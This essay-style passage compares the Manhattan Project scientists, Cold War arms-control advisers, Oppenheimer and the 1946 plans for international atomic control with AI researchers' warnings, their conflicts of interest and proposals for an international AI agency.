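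Congress had to pass some law, since nobody wanted to run atomic energy on wartime powers indefinitely. The scientists had a rival bill to support and had just become famous. They also had allies with their own motives, including Truman's budget officials, who disliked the May–Johnson bill because it would have put the commission largely beyond the president's control. It is hard to say how far the scientists would have got without these allies.

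The Act gave the scientists much less than they had wanted. In February 1946, while McMahon's committee was working on the bill, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Senators added a military liaison committee and turned a section on spreading information into one on controlling it. The revised section created a legal category called "restricted data", which covered practically all information about making atomic weapons, producing the material for them or using that material for power. Such information was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even someone with no connection to the government, until the new commission released it. Anyone who passed it on intending to injure the United States could face the death penalty. The Act also cut off most atomic cooperation with Britain, a wartime partner.

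Under civilian control, the US stockpile grew to more than 31,000 nuclear warheads by 1967. Senator McMahon himself had wanted a much larger arsenal than the country had in 1951. In an excerpt from a book on Cold War strategy, the Harvard historian Benjamin Wilson writes that McMahon told Congress that September that an atomic bomb would become cheaper to make than a tank, and called for thousands of them.

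Hansen lists the Chicago scientists' aims as a warning to Japan, an end to official secrecy over science, an international system of control, and no arms race. They achieved none of these in full, and wartime secrecy became peacetime law. Their real success was civilian control. Hansen claims much more, saying that the regime the scientists fostered has helped keep nuclear weapons from being used in war again. He doesn't show how it did so, and fear of retaliation or luck could also explain why they haven't been used.

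Hansen's comparison with AI also needs some adjusting. In 1946 the scientists wanted to take a technology away from the Army. AI is already in civilian hands, and Hansen complains that companies decide about new technologies out of public sight, much as the Army did. But the Act created a government monopoly, under which no private company could own the material for a bomb or a reactor. An equally strict law for AI would nationalise the leading developers, which Hansen does not propose. The scientists' method carries over best. They organised, found a sympathetic legislator and backed a specific bill against a worse one.

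### Wilson's case against the arms controllers

Hansen extends the model to the Cold War, when scientists campaigned for test bans and arms control agreements. The Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel (2024) similarly claims in the *Bulletin* that many scientists besides Oppenheimer tried to change nuclear weapons policy and that some succeeded. The most serious challenge to this tradition is Wilson's *Strange Stability* (2025), a history of the scientists who advised the American government on nuclear strategy from the 1950s.

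These advisers built their field around "strategic stability", a condition in which neither side would ever want to strike first, even in a crisis or after a false alarm. The way to achieve it was to put missiles in hardened silos and in submarines that an enemy could not find. Each side would know it could retaliate after an attack, and would have no reason to hurry. In the usual account, independent scientists worked this out and used it to restrain the military.

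Wilson disputes both halves of that account in a Harvard Gazette interview, *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025). He says that American strategists talked about protecting their retaliatory weapons before they talked about stability, and that the theory came later to justify a policy they liked for other reasons. He also says the scientists were not independent, because they had ties to weapons contractors and other powerful institutions whose interests shaped their arguments. Wilson calls them "R&D elites" because they recommended more research and development whatever the question was.

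The Cold War advisers argued, for example, that a disarmed world would be unstable because nobody could erase the knowledge of how to make a bomb, so the first country to rearm would have a large advantage. Wilson points out how convenient this argument was for military laboratories. It could still be correct, and the worry about rearmament is real. The argument also starts from the lesson Hansen admires in the Chicago scientists, that knowledge cannot be erased. Hansen takes this as a reason for regulation, while the advisers took it as a reason to keep making weapons.

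Publishers Weekly's review of *Strange Stability* (2025) described the book as a sharp debunking of Cold War mythology and stressed the scientists' financial incentives. Wellerstein endorsed it as "a cautionary tale of collaboration and self-deception". Self-deception is a milder charge than corruption, and Wilson similarly told the Gazette that the scientists sometimes unknowingly served forces they claimed to oppose.

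*Containing science*, a doctoral thesis on the same period, offers another explanation for why scientific dissent achieved so little, putting more of the blame on the government. When scientists gave moral reasons against the arms race, officials questioned the loyalty of some of them. When scientists gave technical reasons, the government promoted other scientists who had technical reasons for the opposite side. At other times it took over its critics' arguments. The two explanations are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. If money was the problem, scientists could fix it by staying independent, but independence would have done little to protect them from officials who doubted their loyalty.

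Wilson's criticism does not directly apply to the campaign of 1945–46. The Chicago scientists earned wages on a wartime project and mostly expected to return to universities. They had a professional interest in being free to publish, but no consulting income that depended on which bill passed.

### The dispute over Bethe and Garwin

Wilson's best-known example concerns missile defence. In 1967 the Johnson administration announced Sentinel, a system of interceptor missiles to protect American cities from a small Chinese attack. The following March, the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin argued against Sentinel in *Scientific American*. Bethe had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, and Garwin, who worked at IBM, had helped design the first hydrogen bomb. Both had sat on the President's Science Advisory Committee. According to the conventional account, as given in The Washington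 Times (2000), the committee thought that decoy warheads would defeat any such system and that the Soviet Union could add missiles more cheaply than the United States could add defences. Bethe and Garwin then published an unclassified version of the case.

In Wilson's version, the two men first submitted a draft that supported a missile defence, and the magazine's editors pushed them to oppose it. A later generation of scientists saw them as models of the independent critic, without knowing that they were also earning money from weapons makers. Wilson repeated the charge in the *Bulletin* in January 2026, causing a row. The *Bulletin*'s *Hans Bethe* page lists four replies, including one from von Hippel and one from Garwin's son Tom.

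In *Responsibility in scholarship*, the historian Barton Bernstein (2026) checked Wilson's account against the documents. Some of his corrections are small. For example, the committee wrote in 1960 that there "may be valid arguments" for one system, but Wilson reported it as saying that there were. A more important correction concerns an 18-page report that the committee's military panel wrote in 1965. Wilson quoted it accurately but left out a warning, early in the report, that deploying missile defences might be to America's "long-term net disadvantage". Bernstein suspects that the panel was uneasy about missile defence and offered its supporters continued research as a compromise.

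The charge of concealment comes off worst. In July 1969 Garwin wrote to every senator to oppose Safeguard, the system that replaced Sentinel under President Nixon. On the first page he said, "I have contributed to the development of the concepts used in Safeguard." Someone hiding his work on missile defence would hardly have told a hundred senators about it. Bernstein also doubts that Garwin consulted for any outside defence contractor after about 1952. (IBM itself did a great deal of military work, so his salary was not entirely separate from it.)

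Bernstein concedes more about the article itself. *Scientific American* said that Bethe and Garwin had shown how to "nullify" any missile defence yet imagined, but the physicists wrote only of reducing a system's effectiveness, which left them room to support a light defence. This difference makes Wilson's account of their views more plausible, though it hardly proves that they deceived anyone, since their narrower wording was in print.

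Bernstein also does not deny that Bethe was financially involved in defence contracting. He asks why Wilson assumes that this shaped Bethe's advice. Wilson admitted that it was hard to say why the physicists accepted the editors' changes, but then guessed at their motive, writing that they "seem to have calculated" that they could oppose the Pentagon publicly and remain insiders. Outsiders cannot easily check this guess because the government has closed Bethe's papers to researchers on national security grounds. Bernstein wants Wilson to put his copies online.

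Wilson once described these people more gently, in his doctoral thesis, *Insiders and outsiders* (2014). There, they joined residents' protests against missile sites and criticised defence policy before Congress while also using their connections at the White House. That seems closer to the evidence than a story of secret collaborators. The insiders could also lose by speaking out. According to von Hippel, in *Richard L. Garwin, 1928-2025*, Nixon disbanded the science advisory committee in 1973, probably in large part because Garwin had gone public on two issues, one of them a supersonic airliner. Von Hippel was a friend and colleague of Garwin's, but if he is right, Garwin's public opposition lost the scientists their best route to the president.

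### AI researchers' pay and shares

Wilson told the Gazette he had a "hunch" that Silicon Valley now supplies some of the most influential R&D elites. J. Nathan Matias (2026) argues for this idea in *Strange Stability*, an August essay named after the book. Matias runs a research group that studies how technology affects communities. He had been reading scientists' 1968 warnings about catastrophe, and they reminded him of the warnings about AI in 2026.

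Matias argues that "stability" could mean whatever its users needed, and that "safety" and "alignment" may work the same way in AI. Companies that get to define those words can use them to steer policy. He also wants people to ask how insiders who give warnings know what they know, and who gains if the public believes them. The problem is worse when the dangers are speculative. He cites a review of Wilson's book by Michael Axel, a naval officer, who observed that policymakers have to rely on experts' forecasts about nuclear weapons because countries rarely use them. Matias suspects that some well-funded people who predict an AI apocalypse want an arrangement like the military-industrial complex, and the job security it brings.

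He repeats Wilson's version of the Bethe and Garwin story, including the contracts with weapons makers, and does not mention Bernstein's objections from four months earlier, so his historical example is weaker than he makes it sound. His general advice to ask who benefits doesn't depend on that example, and he applies it to himself. He says his call for independent evaluation of AI is also a financial argument, because he wants people in universities, nonprofits and auditing firms to have stable jobs doing it.

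Whether AI researchers resemble Wilson's advisers depends partly on how they are paid. Many at the leading companies own shares or options, so they gain directly when the company's value rises. A consultant's fee in the 1960s was a much weaker financial tie. Companies can also use shares to keep people quiet. Until 2024, OpenAI had departing employees sign a promise not to criticise it, and threatened those who refused with the loss of shares they had already earned. It stopped after reporters exposed the practice. In this respect, AI researchers are less like the Chicago scientists of 1945 than Bethe was, and the parallel with Wilson's book is closer than Matias suggests.

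The comparison is looser on concealment. Wilson complained that the public took the arms controllers for independent scientists. Nobody makes that mistake about an engineer who signs a letter as an employee of an AI company, but it is easier to make about a professor who consults for the company or a nonprofit funded by its founders.

It also matters whether the advice serves the adviser's own interests. Wilson's advisers recommended research, which their own institutions would carry out, and Matias describes the policy they supported as "development without deployment". An AI researcher who says that the danger is great and that their company therefore needs more computing power for safety work is giving this kind of advice. One who asks companies to stop training larger models is asking for something that would probably reduce the value of their own shares. The second researcher may still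 be wrong about the danger, but greed is a poor explanation for the request.

Rules for AI fall somewhere in between, since a costly safety requirement could burden a large company but hurt its smaller rivals more. Readers of an open letter can't tell whether its signers would gain or lose from what it proposes unless they know what the signers own. In the third paragraph of his 1969 letter, Garwin gave senators his history with the system, and a researcher who writes to Congress about AI could list shares and consulting fees in about the same space.

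## The Oppenheimer moment

People who want a precedent for an AI researcher's troubled conscience usually choose J. Robert Oppenheimer, although he took no part in the Chicago scientists' dissent. He advised the government to use the bomb, and in October 1945 he supported the War Department's bill on atomic energy while many younger scientists were organising against it.

### Who made the comparison

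The phrase "Oppenheimer moment" caught on in AI after 15 July 2023, when Christopher Nolan spoke in New York following a preview of his film *Oppenheimer*. He said that leading AI researchers "literally refer to this – right now – as their Oppenheimer moment", according to Rolling Stone UK's *Christopher Nolan warns that AI is reaching an ‘Oppenheimer moment’*. Syfy Wire, which attended the event, reported him saying that they wanted to learn what responsibilities scientists have for inventions with unintended consequences. Nolan himself feared that AI systems would end up in charge of nuclear weapons, CGTN (2023) reported. He named no researcher, so the public learned of the phrase through his summary of private conversations.

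Some researchers were certainly talking this way. Four days before the panel, The New York Times published *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI* (Roose, 2023), a report from inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Roose wrote that some employees, also anonymous, had compared themselves to "modern-day Robert Oppenheimers".

People soon used the phrase for opposite purposes. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, used it in a Times essay on 25 July to argue that the United States should build AI weapons. Austria's foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, used it in April 2024 to call for international limits on such weapons. Scientific American's *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI’s Danger* took the physicist's story as a warning about existing harms, such as the exploitation of workers and biased decisions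 in policing and hiring.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, had compared himself with Oppenheimer. In a Times interview published on 1 May 2023, as he left Google, he said that when people used to ask how he could work on something potentially dangerous, he would paraphrase Oppenheimer: "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it." By then he no longer gave that answer. He had made a similar remark to The New Yorker in 2015, saying that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

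Oppenheimer made the original remark in April 1954, at the hearing on his security clearance. He was explaining why he had dropped his opposition to the hydrogen bomb after 1951, when physicists found a design that would work. In the fuller text, which the blog Word and Silence (2019) reprints, he said that you argue about what to do with the discovery "only after you have had your technical success". Hinton's paraphrase left that part out. The full sentence describes scientists building first and discussing the consequences later, which is what critics accuse AI companies of doing.

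By 2023 Hinton had a different excuse. "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have," he told the Times, as Fortune (2023) reported, and he called this "the normal excuse". Unlike curiosity, which explains why a scientist did the work, this excuse is a claim about what other people would have done. Even if that claim is true, one person's refusal might have delayed the invention by years.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told Cade Metz of the Times over dinner in 2019 that the Manhattan Project had been a "project on the scale of OpenAI". OpenAI had fewer than 100 employees at the time. Metz reported this in a 2023 profile, which the NZ Herald (2023) reprinted. Altman also pointed out that he and Oppenheimer share a birthday, and paraphrased him as saying "Technology happens because it is possible." The nearest line in Oppenheimer's own words is about "the deep things in science",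 which he said people found "because it was possible to find them". Anyone who looks may be able to discover a fact about nature, but building the bomb also required $2 billion and a president's approval.

In September 2023, New York Magazine published *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age*. According to Fortune (2023), Altman told the magazine he had "so much sympathy" for the idea that something like OpenAI should be a government project. The day after the film *Oppenheimer* opened, he had posted that he had hoped it would inspire children to become physicists but that it had missed the mark.

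Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, identified with Leó Szilárd rather than Oppenheimer in Bloomberg Originals' *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026), and called for checks and balances on AI. One of his favourite books, Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986), may have influenced his choice. It opens with Szilárd on a London street in 1933, about to think of the chain reaction. Roose found the book popular at Anthropic in 2023, and The Information, a technology news site, reported that late in 2025 the company's book club ordered 100 copies and invited Rhodes to speak. But Amodei's job is much closer to Oppenheimer's, because he directs a leading laboratory and decides what it builds, while Szilárd never ran any part of the Manhattan Project.

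Rhodes does not share his readers' alarm. He told The Information that new technologies always bring a "moral panic", and mentioned preachers in seventeenth-century Britain who called coal "devil's excrement". He thinks society slowly develops legal and cultural controls for each technology. It had decades to do so for coal and cars, so these examples will not reassure anyone who expects AI to become dangerous within a few years.

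### What Oppenheimer did

In May 1945 the committee choosing Japanese cities to bomb met in Oppenheimer's office at Los Alamos. In June a panel of four physicists, Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Arthur Compton and Ernest Lawrence, advised the War Department on how to use the weapon. They recommended telling Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China about it before using it, but saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They wrote that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in the political and military problems of atomic power. In July Oppenheimer kept Szilárd's petition from circulating at Los Alamos. He admitted in 1954 that the panel "didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan".

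Oppenheimer supported using the atomic bomb when his opinion might have mattered most, though he disclaimed any special right to give one. He had discussed the danger of an arms race with Niels Bohr during the war, but he did not raise it publicly until afterwards.

Oppenheimer's most famous line, "Now I am become Death, the destroyer of worlds", is also known only from later accounts. It comes from the *Bhagavad Gita*, a Hindu scripture he had read in Sanskrit. Most people know it from a 1965 NBC documentary, in which he said he had remembered it at the first test, twenty years before. *Time* had printed a version in 1948. His brother Frank, who was beside him at the test, recalled only that they said something like "It worked". The physicist Abraham Pais, a colleague and biographer, suspected that Oppenheimer's account was one of his "priestly exaggerations".

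Historians also question whether the line expresses guilt. In the poem, the god Krishna says it to persuade Arjuna, a prince who does not want to fight, to do his duty as a warrior. James Hijiya, in *The Gita of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2000), argued that Oppenheimer took from the poem a code of conduct under which scientists had a duty to do the science and statesmen had a duty to decide how to use it. Wellerstein likewise puts Oppenheimer in Arjuna's place. If Hijiya and Wellerstein are right, the line AI commentators quote as remorse comes from an argument for going ahead.

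Oppenheimer's meeting with President Truman on 25 October 1945 is better evidence of remorse. He told Truman, "I feel I have blood on my hands." Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin's biography *American Prometheus* (2005) describes a hostile encounter but gives several versions of Truman's reply, because Truman told the story differently over the years. In one he said it would all come out in the wash, and in another he offered a handkerchief. Truman certainly wrote of a "cry-baby scientist" in 1946. Oppenheimer told an audience in 1947 that physicists had "known sin", yet in Tokyo in 1960 he said he did not regret his part in the bomb's technical success.

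Oppenheimer's government career ended over his politics and his advice. In 1949 he chaired a committee that opposed a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, and President Truman overruled it. In 1953 a former congressional aide told the FBI that Oppenheimer was a Soviet spy. President Eisenhower cut him off from secret information, and after 19 days of hearings in 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission refused to restore his clearance. The energy secretary voided that decision in December 2022, citing a flawed process. Mecklin (2023), introducing an interview with Nolan in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, says Oppenheimer's opposition to the hydrogen bomb was the key to his removal.

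His accusers had some grounds for suspicion. Oppenheimer admitted that in 1943 he had lied to security officers about a friend who approached him on behalf of the Soviet Union. Historians still disagree about his links with the Communist Party. Bird and Sherwin think he never joined, while Gregg Herken, in *Brotherhood of the Bomb* (2002), and John Earl Haynes and Harvey Klehr, in *Spies* (2009), think he belonged to a secret unit of the party. None of them believes he was a spy.

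In *An ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ For The Progenitors Of AI* (2023), Gardels feared that Altman would suffer "the other Oppenheimer moment", meaning persecution like Oppenheimer's. Altman had just called for cooperation with Chinese scientists on AI, at a time when Washington was unreceptive to the idea. Amodei, rather than Altman, fell out with the government in 2026, in a dispute unrelated to China.

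### Stop, stay, or leave it to the government

Nolan told Mecklin that Oppenheimer was "the ultimate Rorschach test", and people have drawn different lessons from him about what to do.

Some conclude that the builders should stop. Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Roose that if a developer believes language models could end humanity, the only responsible thing to do is to stop building more advanced ones. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, is the Manhattan Project's example of someone who stopped. He had joined because he feared a German bomb, and he left after learning in late 1944 that Germany had given up its effort.

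Rotblat described his departure from the project in a 1985 article in the *Bulletin*. American security officers had a file that accused him of spying. He showed that most of it was false, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. He later asked others why they had stayed. Most often they said they wanted to see whether the calculations were right, which is the "technically sweet" motive again. Some had hoped to save American lives in the war with Japan, and a few had feared for their careers.

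The physicist Robert Wilson, who led a research division at Los Alamos, looked back on those months with regret and said that leaving "simply was not in the air". In a passage that Word and Silence reprints, he said he did not know of "a single instance" of anyone who left. Rotblat had left, but his silence kept Wilson from knowing it. His departure cleared his own conscience but did not slow the project, and because he kept quiet, it could not give anyone else the idea of leaving.

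AI researchers who resign can say why, which makes resignation a much stronger form of protest than leaving in silence. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic after four months and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Fortune (2026) reported that two current employees, including the head of the company's alignment science team, publicly confirmed some of what he said. Coxon was 27 and far less senior than Rotblat's colleagues at Los Alamos, but a former president commented on his warning and stock traders reacted to it.

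Amodei gave Roose three reasons for staying. Researchers need powerful models to study their dangers, he said, and the discoveries that make models riskier often make them easier to control as well. His third, moral reason was that if everyone with a conscience refused to build AI, only people without one would. Roose found this the least convincing, partly because it assumes that competition won't change a company's motives. Oppenheimer's life partly supports Roose's doubt. He stayed, met the president and chaired an important committee, but the government then ignored his advice on the hydrogen bomb and shut him out. Amodei does have a power that Oppenheimer lacked, because the Army owned the bombs, whereas Anthropic can withhold its own models, as it did with an early version of Claude in 2022.

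Ash Carter, a physicist who became defence secretary, trained under Manhattan Project veterans. In *What I Learned from the People who Built the Atom Bomb* (2017), he recalls that they were at ease with having stayed on the project. They were proud of ending one world war and, as they saw it, deterring another, and they took the risks very seriously. *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (Common Dreams, 2026) is sterner, arguing that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a profound moral and political responsibility. The events of 1945 support this only in part, because the scientists' influence shrank once they had built the bomb. If AI follows the same course, researchers who wait to object until the dangers are clearer may be too late to have much influence.

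The third answer is that the builders should not decide at all. Erik Torenberg, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), made this argument in March 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In late February, the government moved to cut ties with the company.

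Torenberg (2026), in *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, begins with the scene in Nolan's film in which Truman mocks Oppenheimer's guilt. He observes that everyone in the scene assumes the government will decide what to do with the bomb. He then imagines that a private company, the "McBombalds Corporation", had built it. In mid-1945, with an invasion of Japan approaching, its chief executive, Oppenheimer, offers Truman conditional access. The company will stage a demonstration, or ship a bomb with a switch that disarms it over any populated area, but will keep its own arsenal without the switch. Torenberg thinks that if AI is as powerful as Amodei believes, Americans already live in this world. He grants that a person may wish nobody had invented nuclear weapons or superhuman AI, and that the government is not always the best steward of an invention. But he argues that the only choice now is "whom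 to entrust" with such weapons, and that anyone who objects to the government must explain why someone else deserves the power.

The thought experiment shows that a company is in an odd position when it describes its product as a possible threat to civilisation and then negotiates terms of use like any other supplier. Amodei has partly conceded the point. He told *60 Minutes* in November 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few company leaders, himself included, deciding AI's future (Rogelberg 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). Torenberg's imaginary Oppenheimer also agrees that the government should eventually take charge. The two sides disagree about who should decide until there is a law.

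The analogy is weaker on how governments make such decisions. The McBombalds president weighs the invasion and chooses the bomb, but Truman inherited a plan that was nearly complete. General Groves drafted the order to drop the bombs, and it left the timing of later attacks to the military. According to Wellerstein, Truman's clearest decision was his order on 10 August, after Nagasaki, that there be no more atomic attacks without his approval. Torenberg also writes that projections of casualties from an invasion ran into the millions, a claim that has long been disputed. The historian Barton Bernstein found that military planners in June 1945 had expected tens of thousands of American deaths. Others think higher estimates reached Truman.

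The atomic bomb also had only one maker in 1945, while the Pentagon can buy AI from several companies, so a supplier that turns down two uses leaves the government free to go elsewhere. Torenberg treats the decision to build as already settled, which leaves out Rotblat's answer without arguing against it.

Torenberg's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, has a stake in the outcome through its investments in OpenAI and xAI, which compete with Anthropic, and in the weapons maker Anduril. The essay mentions none of these holdings, though the firm's standard notice at the bottom links to a list of its investments. In *Oppenheimer, Inc*, Scott Galloway (2026), who teaches marketing at New York University, uses nearly the same fantasy against investors. He asks whether Americans in 1946 would have let Oppenheimer raise venture capital and sell nuclear weapons to the United Arab Emirates and Procter & Gamble.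 He objects that a few people collect the profits from AI while everyone else carries the risk. Torenberg's remedy, full access for the military, would not change who profits or who carries the risk.

### Flattery and motive

John von Neumann, a mathematician who advised Los Alamos, reportedly said of Oppenheimer's guilt that some people confess to a sin to take credit for it. Critics now say much the same of AI companies. In their view, an engineer who claims to be living through an Oppenheimer moment is claiming to be brilliant, historically important and conscientious. Roose reported in 2023 that some sceptics also saw the industry's warnings as backdoor marketing, since a chatbot powerful enough to wipe out humanity might tempt customers. Ball goes further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, saying that the AI industry itself imposed the story of extinction on the public.

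The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion seventeen days after Amodei published a long essay on AI's dangers in January 2026. Investors usually take longer than that to agree on such a sum, so the essay is unlikely to have produced the deal, though it can't have hurt. The financial interest is enormous in any case, since Fortune put the holdings of Anthropic's seven founders at $200 billion in October 2026. They have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens the argument that they are motivated by greed, but not the argument that they are motivated by vanity or love of power. Altman told Metz in 2023 that he owned no stake in OpenAI and took a salary of about $65,000. Paul Graham, his former mentor, suggested that Altman already had enough money, or else that "he likes power".

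The computer scientist Cal Newport guesses that Silicon Valley's faith in salvation through superintelligence, more than money, drives the leading companies to build risky AI agents, which they could abandon with almost no loss of expected revenue. The revenue claim is doubtful, because Bloomberg Originals credits Anthropic's growth largely to business tools such as Claude Code, which works as an agent. The guess about belief has more support, from two acts that would not have brought in sales. Anthropic held back Claude in 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and gave up a chance to be first. The Information reports that Amodei wrote some of his early memos at OpenAI on computers with no internet connection because he feared hackers.

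Coxon said that after resigning he had nothing to gain from inflating Anthropic's value, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. His colleague Samuel Marks said that more senior employees tended to be more worried. This pattern is harder to interpret, because senior employees usually know more and also own more shares.

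Most of this evidence suggests that the fear is sincere. It does much less to answer the charge of self-importance, because someone who writes memos offline for fear of spies plainly thinks the memos matter. But self-importance is poor evidence that a warning is false. Oppenheimer's colleagues noticed that he enjoyed being famous, but he also warned after the war that the American nuclear monopoly would be short and that an arms race would follow. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

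## International control of the atom as a model for AI

Oppenheimer also helped draft a plan to avoid the arms race he warned about. In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee on the international control of atomic energy, under which an international body would own or supervise all dangerous atomic activity. Byrnes's deputy, Dean Acheson, led the committee with David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power company. They gave the detailed work to a group of consultants, whose leading physicist was Oppenheimer. The plan failed within a year. In 1957 governments created a much weaker body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and people who want an international agency for AI usually have the IAEA in mind.

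### An authority that would own the uranium

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* of March 1946 argued that a treaty banning the bomb would fail even if inspectors enforced it. A country with its own uranium mines and processing plants could say they were for electricity, and the inspectors would have to work out whether this was true. The report proposed that a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, do all the dangerous work itself. The authority would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and take over plants like those at Oak Ridge and Hanford. It would also research atomic explosives, so that no government would learn of a new route to the bomb before it did. Countries, universities and companies could do safer work under licence, such as running small research reactors and, in time, power stations.

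This monopoly would have made inspection much easier. If only the Authority could mine uranium, any other uranium mine would be illegal, and inspectors would not need to find out what it was for. "It is not the motive but the operation which is illegal," the consultants wrote in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. They admitted that a country might hide a single mine or plant, but thought it could not hide every step from the mine to the bomb.

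The Acheson-Lilienthal Report also planned for a breakdown of international control. The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles across countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, its rivals could seize those on theirs.

The weakest part of the plan was a technical proposal to "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another isotope, which the consultants hoped would leave the fuel usable in a power station but not in a bomb. In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), which studies these years for lessons about AI, the historian Waqar Zaidi and the political scientist Allan Dafoe report that other scientists and General Groves criticised the idea as soon as the plan became public, and that it does not work. Without denaturing, the power stations that the plan left under national control would have been much less safe than the consultants assumed.

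### Baruch's version and the Soviet refusal

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal at the UN. According to OSTI's *International control*, the consultants had left out enforcement because they did not want to suggest that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. Baruch thought punishment was central. In his speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he listed five offences, from possessing a bomb to interfering with the Authority's work, and called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" that no member of the Security Council could veto. He wanted speed because he thought a country could seize one of the Authority's plants and have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

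The order of the steps in Baruch's plan mattered much more than the veto, which dominated the debate. The veto mattered little because, as Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace pointed out, if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, including by going to war, whatever the Security Council decided. Under the plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the system of control was working, whereas a survey of Soviet uranium would come near the start. Wallace observed that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium. Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to make concessions of its own.

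Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with disarmament first. Every country would renounce atomic weapons and destroy any it had within three months of the treaty taking effect. The veto would stay, and each country would punish its own violators. The United States could not accept this, since it would have had to disarm first with almost no means of checking on anyone else. Cables published with the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that in November the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, got Stalin's permission to add international inspection to the Soviet position. A scientific adviser had warned Molotov that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose any verification. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining.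 But the Soviet Union could still veto them in the Security Council, so they had no chance of being adopted.

Soviet officials had good reasons to distrust the plan. Inspectors would have located their atomic plants, which an enemy could then bomb, and the United States and its allies had a majority in the UN bodies that would have run the system. But Stalin had started a crash programme to build his own bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. A fairer plan might have worked if the terms were the main obstacle, but no plan would have worked if Stalin was. Zaidi and Dafoe think that several causes would each have been enough to make the negotiations fail. For instance, monitoring thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to the Soviet Union like a threat to its existence. This reading of the evidence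 seems right to me, though nobody tested it by making a fairer offer.

American officials were not very committed either. Vannevar Bush and the chemist James Conant had advised in 1944 that another country could catch up within four years. Groves usually said twenty, and Truman believed him. His estimate relied partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, so most people who heard it could not check it. Officials who expected a Soviet bomb by 1949 would have had a much stronger reason to bargain in 1946.

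### The agency that governments did create

The UN dissolved its atomic energy commission in 1952, and the IAEA began work in 1957. The IAEA promotes civilian nuclear power and checks that governments do not divert nuclear material from it to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promised not to build bombs and agreed to IAEA inspections, while five kept the bombs they had. A country may therefore run its own uranium enrichment plant as long as inspectors can visit. The consultants of 1946 had rejected a similar arrangement as unsafe.

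In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, by which they meant AI far more capable than AGI. The agency would cover any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, and it could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how companies deployed them. Companies could adopt some of the rules voluntarily at first, and individual countries could then enforce them. Smaller models would be exempt, and each country would decide for itself what an AI may say.

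| | Baruch's Authority | IAEA | OpenAI's proposed agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the dangerous facilities | the Authority | governments and companies | AI developers |
| What inspectors look for | any mine or plant outside the Authority | material diverted from civilian use | projects above the threshold that break safety rules |
| What happens to a violator | punishment that no country can veto | a report to the Security Council, where the veto applies | limits on deployment, with no stated penalty for a country that refuses |

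The agency OpenAI proposed would be stronger than the IAEA, which cannot order a country to limit what it does with a legal nuclear plant. The post also suggested that major governments could set up one project for many of the leading developers to join, which is closer to the Atomic Development Authority than to the IAEA. Altman and his colleagues argued against trying to stop superintelligence, partly because stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime". But an agency that had to find every large AI project in the world would need much of the same surveillance.

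António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, also supported an AI agency modelled on the IAEA in 2023. His language has since changed. On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, he asked governments to agree within a year on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He wanted countries to share information about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported that agreed safety measures and testing could be a starting point. Neither Xinhua's report nor The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) includes a comparison with the IAEA or the atom.

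The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because "we acted to hold their makers to account", as quoted in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He was talking about safety rules for an industry, with nuclear energy as one of three examples, whereas in 2023 he had cited an agency that keeps governments from building bombs.

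### When radical plans seemed reasonable

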